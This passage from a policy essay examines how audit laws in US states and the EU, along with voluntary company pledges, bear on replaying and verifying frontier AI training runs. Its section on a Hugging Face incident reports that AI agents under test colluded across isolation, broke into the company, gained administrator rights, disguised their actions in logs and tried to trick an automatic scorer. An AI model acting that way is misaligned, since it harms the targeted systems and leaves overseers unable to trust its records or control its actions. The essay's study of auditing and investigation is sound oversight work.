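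The auditor must get "all materials reasonably necessary" for this job. Whether that includes training records depends on what the trainer promised. If the trainer states in its framework that it removes instructions for making dangerous viruses from the training data, the auditor would need to see the filtering code and some of the data. The auditor could also argue that only the data order and a few checkpoints would show that the trainer had used the filtered data. That argument would be much weaker if the trainer promised only to test the finished model. In either case, a trainer that had already deleted its checkpoints would not have broken any rule in the act about keeping them.

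A trainer that wanted replay audits could use the same mechanism by promising in its framework to keep replayable records. The act would then oblige it to keep them, and the annual auditor would have to check whether it had.

The trainer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can forbid taking notes or copying, keeping or removing material. If the trainer agreed, the auditor could still supervise a replay on the trainer's own cluster. But the trainer could refuse to send checkpoints to a neutral cluster.

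The act also limits who could carry out a replay and how they could be paid. The auditor and the trainer may not have a financial interest in each other, which would exclude a cloud provider that had invested in the trainer. The trainer may not base any payment on the audit's results, so it probably couldn't pay auditors for each planted deviation they find, as one of the schemes described earlier proposes.

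The trainer must keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. It has no similar duty to keep the evidence behind the report, so a later investigator might be able to read the auditor's conclusions but not test them. The fines are small for companies of this size, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The cheapest spot check in the earlier example of a run the size of Grok-3's would cost $1.9 million, more than the maximum fine for a first violation.

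### California and New York: rules without a duty to be audited

California's governor approved two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't require any company to hire one or undergo an audit. A company might still choose an audit, because one done under the state's standards counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues the company over harm caused by its AI.

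The criteria in SB 813 concern a model "in operation". An organization could therefore qualify because it tests finished models well, even if it cannot check how a company trained them.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors themselves. According to the text posted by CalMatters, a Californian news organization, auditors who check compliance with state law must register from 2029. They have no right of access under the law, but several of its rules would suit a replay audit:

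- The auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access, much as an accountant's qualified opinion does.
- The auditor must keep the documentation needed to support its results for at least ten years.
- The auditor may not evaluate its own work, so a company that built the trainer's replay software could not audit a run that used it.

None of these rules covers the trainer's own records, so the trainer is free to delete the checkpoints that a second auditor would need to repeat a replay.

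New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It does not require independent audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have made large developers record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep those records until five years after they stopped deploying the model. But that rule covered tests of the model and not the training, and lawmakers have since rewritten much of the act to resemble California's existing law on frontier AI.

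More audit rules may follow. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, that would have the government license organizations to audit large developers. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, predicts that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit", according to the legal news service MLex (2026).

### The European Union: strong powers, thin records

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives a public authority more power than any of the American laws above. Providers of general-purpose models (such as large language models) must write technical documentation and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the model's design, the training method, the type and origin of the data, how the provider selected and filtered the data, the amount of computing used and the training time. Providers of open-source models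 are exempt unless their models pose what the act calls systemic risk.

This documentation describes the training but would not let anyone repeat it. For the small run of 1,000 steps, the trainer could accurately document that it used 32,000 examples from three named sources, filtered out duplicates and trained for two hours. An auditor would still not know the order of the examples or have any model state to start from.

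The public summary of training content contains even less. In the Commission's template, the trainer lists the main datasets and, for text collected from the web, the top 10% of domains by amount of content. An auditor with access to a sample of the training data could look for contradictions, such as a very large website missing from the list, but the summary would not help the auditor find a few thousand undeclared documents.

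Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can ask a provider for any further information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through the provider's programming interface or by other technical means, "including source code". Refusing access is one of the grounds on which it can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

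The Commission could probably use these powers to request checkpoints or training logs if it could show that it needed them. Its power to make a provider rerun a segment is less clear. The act refers to evaluating the model, which most naturally means testing the finished product, and a provider could argue that a replay goes further. The provider could also truthfully answer that it no longer had the checkpoints. Signatories of the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to keep their documentation for ten years, but that documentation contains descriptions, not the training state.

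The act has stronger rules on data for high-risk systems, such as some of those used in hiring or medicine. National authorities can demand full access to the training, validation and test datasets. However, the EU has postponed the main duties for these systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Full access to a dataset also does not show the order in which a trainer used the examples.

### What companies have offered voluntarily

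Donald Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so each auditor's access will depend on what the company agrees to.

The pledges on embedded evaluators could lead to closer access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator who was present during a run could see hashes as the trainer produced them, which would make it much harder to invent a record afterwards. But neither pledge gives outsiders any enforceable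 rights, and an evaluator working in the building would not automatically have permission to read training logs.

Outside evaluators have already had considerable access to finished models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, use their most capable internal models. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. METR assessed the risks of AI agents that the companies use internally, but did not check how any company had trained its models.

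### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigate at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings. The investigation covered the agents' behaviour during an evaluation, not a training run, but it is a well-documented example of what a company will show outsiders after something goes wrong.

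The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board the agents used to communicate. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They did not have direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and had to ask for any further data. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers too.

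METR established from these records that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

OpenAI chose the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators questioned how complete the data was, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196. The investigators then picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity. An auditor of a training run could check for missing records in a similar way, by taking entries from a log that someone else keeps and looking for the matching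 entries in the transcript.

The investigators had to take several things on trust:

- OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts. The investigators saw no sign that it had.
- OpenAI estimated that the copied board held at least 95% of the messages the agents had sent through the same software system. METR found this plausible but did not check it carefully.
- OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. By the day before, agents had gained administrator rights on machines that ran the system, so METR could not rule out that they had altered some messages.
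- At least 7% of the transcripts contained actions that an agent had deliberately disguised. Those that METR found were small and obvious, but it could not exclude better forgeries.

If a separate machine had hashed the messages and transcripts as they appeared, the investigators could have detected later changes. Hashes would not have exposed the disguised actions, because the system's records of them were false from the start. A trainer could also hash a false record, but an auditor who has the checkpoints can expose it by replaying that segment of training.

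Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the incident. METR caught some of the agents' mistakes, expected there were more, and could not rule out that the agents had lied.

OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment except computing credits, which it valued at about $400,000. But it acknowledged that it had considered whether a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

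Some readers thought the terms were too restrictive. In a comment on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, one reader criticized OpenAI for demanding them. The reader wanted access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, and suggested that the law should require it after serious incidents.

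The agreed scope did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, although METR had argued shortly before that a full investigation should. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, search the training data for similar incidents, and find out whether particular reinforcement learning runs had encouraged the behaviour. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggested removing parts of the training data and seeing how the resulting model differed.

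That last experiment would depend on the same records as a replay audit. If the trainer had kept the data order and a checkpoint from just before the suspicious data, investigators could resume training from that checkpoint with and without that data. With only the final weights, they would have to retrain the model from the start, and could not be sure that any difference came from the removed data.

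### Should the law require replayable records?

Public debate has mostly been about how much auditors should be allowed to see, rather than what trainers should have to keep. A law could treat these questions separately, requiring a trainer to publish hashes of its files during a run and keep the files under its own control, but letting an auditor open them only after a serious incident or on a court's order.

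METR's request for access to training data is the most practical argument for keeping records. Investigators often do not know which records matter until something goes wrong, which may be months after training has finished, and a right of access does not help if the trainer has already deleted the files. Shavit's scheme for enforcing limits on large training runs also depends on keeping records, because a trainer has to produce the weights behind any hash that inspectors find on its chips.

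Keeping checkpoints might also deter misconduct. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) lists better compliance among the main benefits of outside review. Stored checkpoints could extend that benefit beyond the date of the audit, because a trainer could not know what methods an auditor would have in five years. The effect would depend on the penalty for losing the checkpoints. If the penalty were $1 million and the checkpoints might expose misconduct that would cost the trainer far more, a dishonest trainer would destroy them.

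Some proposed auditing standards seem to need records of this kind, even if they do not focus on replay. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) calls for auditors to have deep and secure access to non-public information. It defines four levels of assurance, from an audit over a limited period to continuous verification that should withstand deception. At the highest level, an auditor could not rely on the trainer's description of a run alone, and would need either replayable records or some other technical proof.

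Homewood and colleagues also name security risks, cost and damage to a company's reputation as the main drawbacks of outside review. Stored checkpoints pose a greater security risk than most documents because a thief could use many of them as working models. The Illinois legislature evidently took such risks seriously when it allowed trainers to forbid copying. Encryption would help, especially if the trainer and an outside party each held part of the key, but someone would have to guard the files for years.

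The cost includes slower training as well as storage. In the tests by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues described earlier, deterministic training was 1.6% to 8.2% slower. At the price assumed earlier, that would add between about $10 million and $52 million to the cost of a run the size of Grok-3's. This assumes that the auditor can use the same type of chip.

Privacy is harder to reconcile with retention. European data protection law generally forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it, and gives people a right to have it erased in some circumstances. A law that made trainers keep all their training data would give them a reason to store scraped personal information for years. Lawmakers could let trainers honour deletion requests and have the auditor report the affected segments as unchecked, but a dishonest trainer might then use such requests as an excuse to remove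 evidence.

These objections apply mainly to checkpoints, training data and deterministic software. They are much weaker for smaller records such as code, settings, seeds, data order, chip layout, restarts and hashes, which take up little space and would expose few personal details if stored under the trainer's control. Requiring these records for every very large run seems justified even if lawmakers are unsure about the rest. With these records and just a few checkpoints, investigators could repeat part of a deterministic run, although they might have to replay a long stretch to reach the steps in question.

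California may be the first place where officials could define such a record. Its agency must consult AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies before it sets the criteria for verification organizations. It could ask those organizations to show that they can replay a segment from a trainer's transcript. But unless the state also required audits, the criteria would affect only trainers that chose to hire one of these organizations.
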